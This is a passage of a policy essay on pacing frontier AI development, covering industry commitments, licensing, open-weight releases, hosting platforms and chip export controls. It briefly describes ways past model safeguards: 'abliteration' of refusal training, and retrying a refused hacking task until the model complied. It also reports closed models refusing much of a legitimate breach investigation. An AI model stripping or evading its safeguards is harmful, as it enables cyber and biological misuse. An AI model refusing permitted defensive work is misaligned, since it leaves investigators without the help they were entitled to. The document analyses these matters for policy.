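Labs could begin with conditional commitments, each promising to slow down if the others do. If both labs in the table make this promise and can check that the other keeps it, the only possible outcomes are 3 each and 2 each, so both pace. Neither risks being the only one to slow down. But with more labs, one refusal can release all the others from their promises. A commitment that took effect once, say, four of the five leading labs had joined would survive a single refusal, but those four would have to accept some loss to the fifth. Labs that negotiated the terms among themselves would also face the antitrust problem again.

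A licensing requirement would cover the fifth lab, because the government could refuse to let any company train or release a model above some threshold until it met the conditions. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and releases, which is close to licensing. Losing permission to operate would be a much larger penalty than most fines. But licensing would need a new law, and it would give officials the power over individual companies that they used abruptly in June. Labs could also follow the letter of the rules without serving their purpose. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own use.

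Contracts could put pressure on labs without a licensing law. Cloud providers could rent chips only to labs that accept a limit on research, and federal agencies could set the same condition when they buy AI services. The cloud condition works best on labs that rent their computing power, and would affect Google much less because it builds its own data centres. The labs could also sign a contract with each other that set damages for racing, but a court would not enforce it if it broke antitrust law.

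Congress could reward labs for joining by limiting what victims of an AI accident may claim from a lab that had followed the pacing rules. This might attract companies that fear a ruinous judgment, but it would also weaken their reason to take precautions the rules don't mention. Amodei opposes the idea. He wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, and thezvi agrees. A milder version would let labs cite their compliance as evidence of care without guaranteeing that they win. That would be fairer to victims but give labs less reason to join.

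#### A single national project

The government could also end the race among American labs by leaving only one project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how such a project might work but takes no position on whether it is a good idea. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.

She suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim all the compute needed for frontier training. Nobody else could then train a frontier model, though the labs would remain private companies. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

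Her design includes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject each new training run. Engineers would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The thresholds for reporting would be lower than those for stopping, giving the board some warning. Either the leaders or the technical staff could call an emergency pause. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

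A project like this could slow down without any domestic rival's agreement, but it might also choose to race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI, and a board appointed for that purpose would face pressure to approve the next run. The project would also concentrate great power in a few officials, and a spy inside it could steal the American industry's best work. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. Since the government can't yet verify how five labs use their compute, it seems much too early for it to take over their work.

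### Would the rules shut out newcomers?

Since July, critics have argued more pointedly that large labs want rules to protect themselves. Il Foglio calls Amodei's plan a case of "raising rivals' costs", in which Anthropic accepts a constraint voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, similarly argues that big labs can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't.

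The arithmetic supports him. Six METR evaluators equal about 0.1 percent of the roughly 5,600 Anthropic employees Trask counted on LinkedIn, but they would equal 12 percent of the staff at a 50-person start-up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, far more than most young companies could spend. It also questions METR's independence, saying that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These connections are another reason for a government scheme to choose the evaluators itself, though they don't show that METR's findings are biased.

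Amodei argues that the rules should apply only at the frontier. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt smaller companies that don't work there. A threshold based on revenue or training compute, like California's, would exempt nearly every start-up. If his waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it would hold back the leaders most and give companies behind them time to catch up.

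A company just approaching the frontier would have the most to lose from such an arrangement. If every lab could use at most 5 percent of its chips for capability research, a leader with 100,000 chips could use 5,000, while a newcomer with 10,000 could use only 500. The newcomer might have overtaken the leader by devoting nearly all its chips to research, but the rule would keep its research capacity at a tenth of the leader's. The government could reduce this effect by giving every lab the same fixed allowance, but it would have to treat affiliated companies as one to prevent a company from multiplying its allowance by splitting up.

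The charge is strongest against an antitrust exemption that would let the leading labs agree on the limits in private. A public law with a high threshold is easier to defend, provided that smaller developers have a say in drafting it. Karpf accepts that competition is pushing labs towards the worst outcomes but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast the others may go. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, also worries about the regulator, complaining that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

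Several American developers are already outside at least one of the current arrangements. Microsoft is not part of the Accord, and Meta was not part of CAISI's testing agreements in May. Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Amazon, which builds its own models, had joined neither. Any of these companies, or a start-up that doesn't exist yet, could be the third lab in the example.

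## How could open-source developers take part?

A developer can join a pacing arrangement and still weaken it by publishing a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can use the model outside the arrangement. OpenAI hopes to work with the open-source community on pacing, but nobody can sign an agreement on that community's behalf. Its members range from Nvidia to volunteers who adapt models in their spare time, and each can make promises only about its own work.

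### What changes when a developer releases the weights

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June because it had kept the weights private. The developer of a closed model can also monitor for misuse, fix safeguards that people bypass, and ban users. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses all of these options once it releases the weights.

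Some protection is in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. But people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. One method, "abliteration", finds the activity inside the model that leads to a refusal and suppresses it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by trying again a few times.

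Releasing a model's weights also makes a pacing rule harder to enforce. An auditor inside a lab can check whether staff are using a new model for AI research. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way, because users run their own copies and the developer never sees their requests. A small team could have the model write better training code, but running thousands of copies as researchers would take a large cluster of chips, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding.

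### What outsiders can test without permission

Open weights make a model easier to examine. CAISI can test an American lab's unreleased model only if the lab agrees, but it needed no agreement to test GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

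Outside tests can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI ran a different set of tests in April, some with unpublished questions, and found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, the month of its release. Other researchers can download these models and repeat the public tests to check CAISI's results on them.

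Officials could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 less thoroughly because they did so in July, before the company had released the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's hosting limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, with less certainty than usual.

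### Defenders and attackers

The July breach showed how open weights can help defenders. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which, according to Fortune (2026), "refused a large part of that work". The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of days, and none of the passwords and keys in the log left the company's systems.

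Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack, though it did not conclude that labs should drop their safeguards. Closed labs could meet part of defenders' need by giving verified investigators a less restricted model, but the investigators would have to wait for approval and send their logs to the lab.

Attackers can use the same models. Open-source projects often publish the code of a security fix before their users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the group's researchers reported in late October that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers could ship updates faster in response, but they would have to change how they work, while an attacker would only have to download the model.

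### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, four days before the employees' statement on pacing, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter in support of open weights. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open-weight models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training their own, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also claim that open weights improve safety because many researchers can look for flaws in an open model, while a closed one may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

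The signatories concede that developers lose control of model weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't discuss pacing. Their wording allows for later restrictions, but they don't explain when those would be appropriate.

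The letter began with 25 companies and had 77 signatories by the time Anthropic replied on 27 July, according to PPC Land. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. The signatories include model developers such as Mistral and Reflection, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI. These groups would have to play different parts in any pacing arrangement.

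Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observes that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. They included server makers, cloud operators, software companies and venture funds. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that wider adoption of AI would increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia followed the letter with an Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include xAI and Thinking Machines. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's business model helps predict its view of open weights. Google and OpenAI are partial exceptions because they sell mostly closed models but signed within days, though signing did not oblige them to publish any weights.

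These interests don't make the claims false. AISI's tests support the claim about cost: on tasks that both models solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Anthropic's similarly capable Opus 4.6 about $15. The safety claim is weaker because it relies on a comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its developers publish a fix and most users want to install it. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but an attacker will keep using the old one.

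### Anthropic's position

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Some people accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it publishes the weights. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, a danger he thinks open weights may increase. He wants controls on chips and on industrial-scale distillation, as well as mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

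Amodei agrees with the letter about access and competition, but doubts that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He would settle such questions by testing models before release. Testing is a better basis for a rule than either side's general view of openness, because whether attackers or defenders benefit more may differ between hacking and biology, and from one model to the next.

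Such a rule would still affect open developers more. Suppose a closed model and an open one could both help an amateur make a dangerous virus if they had no safeguards. The closed lab could pass the test by filtering requests on its servers, but the open developer would have to show that its model was safe even after a stranger had removed the safeguards. Above some level of capability, the rule could therefore prevent open release altogether. That may be right for a truly dangerous model, but it explains why open developers might not see mandatory testing as routine.

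The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. The firm would base rules on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. Amodei's proposal is close to this, but it could also favour large companies if testing were expensive.

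### How far behind are open models?

A pacing rule cannot ignore open models, because they are only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Who measured it | When | Capabilities | Lag behind closed models |
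|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the general gap as widening slightly since October 2025, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that signed the open-weights letter, complains that both CAISI and Epoch test coding with very simple software instead of the tools developers train their models to use. AISI thinks its own method slightly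 underestimates what open models can do, but it warns that open developers may not match the large jumps closed models made in April.

A limit on closed models alone would therefore work only for a short time. If closed labs stopped and open developers continued at their old speed, open developers would close a gap of four to eight months in four to eight months. If closed labs slowed to half speed, catching up would take 8 to 16 months. After that, the most capable models in the world could be ones the limit did not cover.

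The true period could be longer. The lag compares released models, and closed labs have stronger unreleased ones. Open developers also learn from closed models, partly through distillation, so they would probably slow down too. Even so, Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap research compute aims for a one-year delay, which is longer than any measured lag, so it would need open developers to take part or at least advance more slowly than they do today.

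Slowing only closed models would also give defenders less time to prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If every closed lab applied Anthropic's six-week delay and open models did not slow down, a four-month lead would shrink by more than a third.

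American open developers could only partly close this gap. The leading open-weight models in the government tests all came from Chinese companies. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index of model capabilities, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A limit that only American open developers accepted would barely slow the open frontier today. The limit would matter more if the government helped these developers catch up, as the letter's signatories want.

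### Testing before release, and releasing in stages

Letting outsiders test a capable model before its weights are published, while the developer can still decide not to release them, is the most useful commitment an open developer could make. Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Reflection could each commit to this. CAISI is already the government's main contact for companies that want testing. Two of the labs that have agreements with it, Google and OpenAI, have released open-weight models as well as closed ones.

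The test would have to be tougher than the ones CAISI has published. CAISI left the open models' refusal training in place, although it warns that users can remove it. To measure what the developer is about to release, testers should first remove the refusal training and give the model some extra training on dangerous tasks, because attackers would do the same.

Kimi K3 shows that officials can test an open-weight model before its weights are due to be published. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July. They found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But Moonshot had made no public promise to wait for the results or act on them, so the case is not evidence that early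 testing changes what a developer does.

Kimi K3 also went through a simple staged release. A developer could extend this by offering a hosted version first, then giving the weights to selected defenders, and publishing them only after a fixed number of months. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it released increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, but two graduate students published a copy of the largest version before OpenAI did. A staged release by one developer gives the public time to prepare only if no competitor releases a comparable model sooner, so developers with similar models would have to agree on the schedule. That could raise the same antitrust questions as an agreement between closed labs, but a minimum period set by law would avoid them.

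### Which developers could a rule exempt?

A rule that applied to every small project would be unfair and probably unenforceable, so nearly everyone in this debate wants to exempt models below a capability threshold. Congress or a state would have to write the exemption. All developers could do is promise to submit models above the threshold.

California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue would miss some highly capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-seventeenth of California's threshold, yet the model scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's 150. Z.ai had only $105 million in revenue in 2025. An American company with a model like Kimi K2.5 and revenue like Z.ai's would fall below both thresholds.

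A threshold based on test results would catch such a company while exempting a university group with a weak model. But developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it. CAISI could reduce the burden of testing by publishing a cheap preliminary test that developers run themselves, with a full examination only for models that score near the limit.

Modified models are harder to deal with. Suppose a company releases a model just below the threshold, and a small team downloads it and pushes it above the threshold with extra training. The team may have no lawyer and may not know the rule exists. The original developer could prevent some of these cases by testing, before release, how far extra training raises the score, but it can't foresee every improvement. So officials would need a margin below the threshold, and developers would object to a wide one.

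### Hosting platforms and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most people get open models from a few websites. A platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub could promise not to host a model above the threshold until its developer supplied test results, and to remove versions altered for a forbidden purpose. This would reach small teams that never deal with the government. It would also take little work, since most uploads are far too weak to need checking.

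Platforms can remove a model from their own sites. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on abusive forum posts. But removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and people can share weights without a platform. In 2023 someone posted a public link to Meta's LLaMA weights about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. A platform's checks are therefore most useful for delaying ordinary users and helping careful developers follow the rules, and they would not stop a determined attacker.

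Companies that run open models for customers, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, have more control. They can block dangerous requests and cut off a customer who appears to be directing a large automated research project. Many users depend on them because the largest models need expensive hardware, such as the data-centre chips on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. This control weakens with time as users become able to run comparable models themselves. Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier-level performance reached consumer hardware within a year.

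Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the platform open, The Next Web reported. The purchase would put the leading platform for open models under a company that also makes most of the chips for running them, publishes its own models and has signed the White House Accord. The government could then discuss several kinds of commitment with one company. But the Accord contains no promises about hosting other developers' models, and Nvidia benefits from having as many models in use as possible. Competing developers might also suspect Nvidia of applying the checks more strictly to them. Imposing the same legal duty on every large platform, with a right of appeal, would be safer than relying on Nvidia's goodwill.

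### Safeguards that survive release

Open developers would have more freedom if they could build safeguards that users could not remove. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if someone with the model's weights would need a great deal of skill, data or compute to defeat it. Any developer could promise to use tamper-resistant safeguards, and it is best to build them in during training, because safeguards added later are usually easier to undo.

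Open-source developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of their training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI trained models with about 7 billion parameters after removing text relevant to biological weapons. The models kept their ordinary abilities and did not regain the missing knowledge even after extra training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request. The models were also small, so the method may work less well at the frontier.

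Amodei mentions recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI company, on modular training. This method aims to keep certain knowledge in a separate part of the model, so that the developer can leave that part out of the public version. AISI thinks several such methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination, but none guarantees safety.

Tamper-resistant safeguards are better suited to preventing biological misuse than to pacing AI development. A model can be good at programming without knowing how to make a virus more infectious. It is much harder to remove the ability to do AI research from a model that is good at mathematics and programming, because AI research consists largely of those skills. The safeguards could therefore make some open models safe enough to publish without doing much to slow automated AI research.

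### Building the tools and writing the standards

Open-source developers could contribute to pacing by building the software that inspectors use, without accepting any limit on their models. Rival labs and foreign governments have more reason to trust a tool if they can read its code. Nonprofits, universities and individual programmers could help, and no one would have to speak for the whole community.

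Open-source tools already help the government test models. CAISI ran many of its tests of DeepSeek and GLM models with Inspect, free software that AISI developed for evaluations. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for computing on confidential data. They are looking for ways to run a test while the lab keeps its model secret and the tester keeps the questions secret. Similar tools might one day let an inspector check a lab's compute records without seeing its code, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a frontier lab.

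A lab that wants to cheat can study open inspection code for weaknesses, but inspectors can publish the code and still keep the test questions, the choice of samples and the timing of checks secret. Outsiders may also find the weaknesses first, particularly if the government pays for reports of them.

Open-source developers could also help write the standards that these tools would check. NIST has announced a consortium with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, and organisations such as EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation could ask for seats. The Linux Foundation has relevant experience because it maintains the licence under which Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Accord's signatories are coordinating through the Frontier Model Forum, whose four founders mainly sell closed models or access to them. The Forum might write a standard that a developer can meet only by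 controlling every copy of its model, which an open developer cannot do.

A seat would give open developers influence over the rules without committing them to comply. It could also go to a company that doesn't represent most of them. Nvidia and Meta can afford to attend every meeting, but their interests differ from those of a volunteer project or a university laboratory. Separate seats for large developers, hosting platforms and nonprofits would represent the community better than a single open-source seat.

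The White House has announced no role for open-source organisations in the Super Intelligence Force, though some could qualify as the AI companies or public interest groups it must consult. Nvidia is the most obvious advocate for open models among the Accord's signatories, which makes its commercial interest harder to separate from the open-source community's. Open-source groups could also send proposals on release testing and hosting to the president's science advisers, for their study of model control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the advisers, has publicly championed open-weight AI.

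## What can be done about developers who stay out?

Some developers would decline to join a US-led pacing mechanism, and others would never be invited. The US government's options for dealing with them depend mostly on where they are and what they need from the United States.

| Non-participant | Levers that apply | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| US company that refuses | Court orders, licences, contracts, pressure on suppliers | No pacing law exists, and training can move abroad |
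| Foreign company that sells in the United States | Access to customers, procurement bans, sanctions | The company can give up the market, and published weights keep circulating |
| Foreign lab beyond US reach | Chip controls, limits on remote access, action against distillation | Smuggling, rented chips, rival chipmakers |
| Dispersed group on shared or rented hardware | Identity checks by cloud providers, checks by hosting platforms | Each member is small, and the compute needed keeps falling |

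### A US company that refuses

An American company that stays out today breaks no law. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign the Accord, which carries no penalty for declining. If Congress made pacing compulsory, American companies would be the easiest non-participants to deal with, because US courts have power over them and their suppliers.

The company could try to move its training abroad, and current export controls would do little to stop it. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But the rule exempts companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as their suppliers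 file reports. It also formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. An American lab could therefore build a cluster in Malaysia and train its next model there without a chip licence.

The exemption makes sense in a rule meant to keep chips from China, but it depends on a developer's nationality rather than on whether the developer accepts limits. A pacing law would have to apply to American companies abroad, and perhaps to American engineers too. As a precedent, Americans have needed a licence since October 2022 to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

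### A foreign company that sells in the United States

The US government can't order a French or Chinese developer to slow down at home, but it could make compliance a condition of selling to Americans. This would work best on a company that earns much of its money in the United States.

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports emerged that the administration was reviving a push for a much blunter measure, a ban on Chinese models. Officials wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might sanction their makers, Tom's Hardware reported. He claimed that officials had found watermarks from American language models in Chinese systems.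 A watermark can show that output from an American model got into the training data, but not how it got there, because people post a great deal of AI-written text online.

The industry objected almost unanimously to a ban. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American firms should be free to use Chinese models and called claims of Chinese backdoors a misconception. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models. Amodei also opposed a ban as protectionist and ineffective. Forlini doubts that principle alone explains the objections, since Replit, for example, builds its products on other companies' models.

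The government had not imposed the ban by autumn. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that in late November the United States was still holding off on listing DeepSeek.

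The Entity List restricts what others may export to a company, so adding DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to obtain American technology, but Americans could still download its weights. To prohibit their use, the Commerce Department might turn to its rules on technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Those rules are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials", and users could argue that the exemption covers published weights.

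Procurement bans face fewer legal obstacles because a government can decide what its own staff use. In early 2025, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from government devices. That December, Congress passed a defence act requiring the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Such bans protect official data, but they put little pressure on a lab that gives its weights away and earns nothing from the US government. They would have more effect on a foreign company that wanted federal contracts.

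### A foreign lab beyond US reach

A lab that both trains and sells its models in China would not be hurt much by losing American customers. It may still need American chips, so the US government's main leverage over it is the export controls that began in October 2022.

The controls have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, and began judging applications case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

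The limit could still give China a lot of computing power. If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could seek licences to sell 100,000 to China. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Selling older chips would keep China behind only if the newest ones kept improving quickly, so the policy would work poorly alongside a long slowdown in the United States.

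#### Renting what a company may not buy

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre that somebody else owned.

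The November rule addresses that arrangement. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the threshold to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate of 750 H100s or H200s. Both figures can be right, because one of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips has more than twice the processing performance of an H100.

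The law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, but 750 H100s training continuously could perform nearly 10^25 FLOP in a year. They could match the estimated training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about seven months. The rule should therefore stop Chinese labs from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier-scale run, but not from renting enough to train some near-frontier models.

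BIS anticipated several ways around the limit. Data centres that share work as a single system count together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive. The limit also covers indirect use, such as when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks. The exporter has to report this use to BIS, but BIS would still need a way to find out if the same chips later trained a language model.

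#### Identity checks

A limit on remote access works only if data centres know their customers. In January 2024 Biden's Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models, but it never completed the rule. The November rule instead requires chip exporters to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. Holland & Knight warns that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. A data centre that wants to buy more chips therefore has a reason to check its customers.

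Front companies and resellers can hide a customer's identity, and a small provider may lack the means to investigate. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters must also tell recipients to follow the customer-check guidance, so each company relies on the honesty of the next. Governments can help by collecting information that does not come from customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

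A customer can answer honestly about its ownership and still reveal little about what it is doing. A Brazilian or British start-up with no link to a restricted country would pass the November checks even if it exceeded a pacing limit. Cloud providers could check for this if the law required them to report very large training jobs and who ordered them.

#### Can BIS regulate a rented chip?

BIS used to advise that providing computing power fell outside its export regulations, because the provider sent nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The bill is not law. A data-centre operator could cite the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill in a court challenge to the remote-access rule, although the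 challenge would be stronger where BIS controls the later computing service than where it controls the shipment of chips.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user was a Chinese company, and it wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". Companies that thought they were obeying the law may not volunteer evidence against themselves, and a dispute over past conduct could distract officials from enforcing the new rule.

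It is too early to see the rule's effects. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get licences, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS, which must enforce the rule, may therefore be less committed to it than they are.

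#### The enforcement record

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how slowly enforcement can move. US authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department did not add it and six related companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. These were the department's first additions since October 2025. By then Megaspeed and Nvidia had reportedly done $12 billion in deals (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

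Specialists disagree about how much the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, a former export control official, noticed that the department had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Since factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI processors, he thinks the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's supply. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI processors wherever they are made. On that reading, the listing matters because BIS will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default, and omitting Footnote 4 would leave a gap only for less powerful chips.

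Enforcement also risks retaliation from China, whose foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in response to the November rule. China could restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need, though NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thinks this would wreck the trade truce between the two countries. An administration that wants to keep the truce has a reason to enforce its own controls leniently.

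#### Have the controls slowed anyone down?

Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge says that Chinese AI companies get by with a mix of older Nvidia chips and domestic ones, but that those at the cutting edge need better hardware. He told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that China's own chipmakers can't meet demand. The surge in South-East Asian imports also suggests that the controls hindered Chinese companies, because companies don't usually rent chips abroad when they can easily buy them at home. None of this evidence shows how far Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls.

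Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expects the limits on remote access to raise costs and slow innovation at Chinese AI companies, but also to help Chinese chipmakers, which now have the whole domestic market. Triolo says chip supply could begin to catch up next year. Each new restriction may therefore slow Chinese AI companies for now but make the next restriction less effective.

Chip controls can still affect a developer that has published its weights, because serving many users takes hardware. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

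### Learning from the leaders' models

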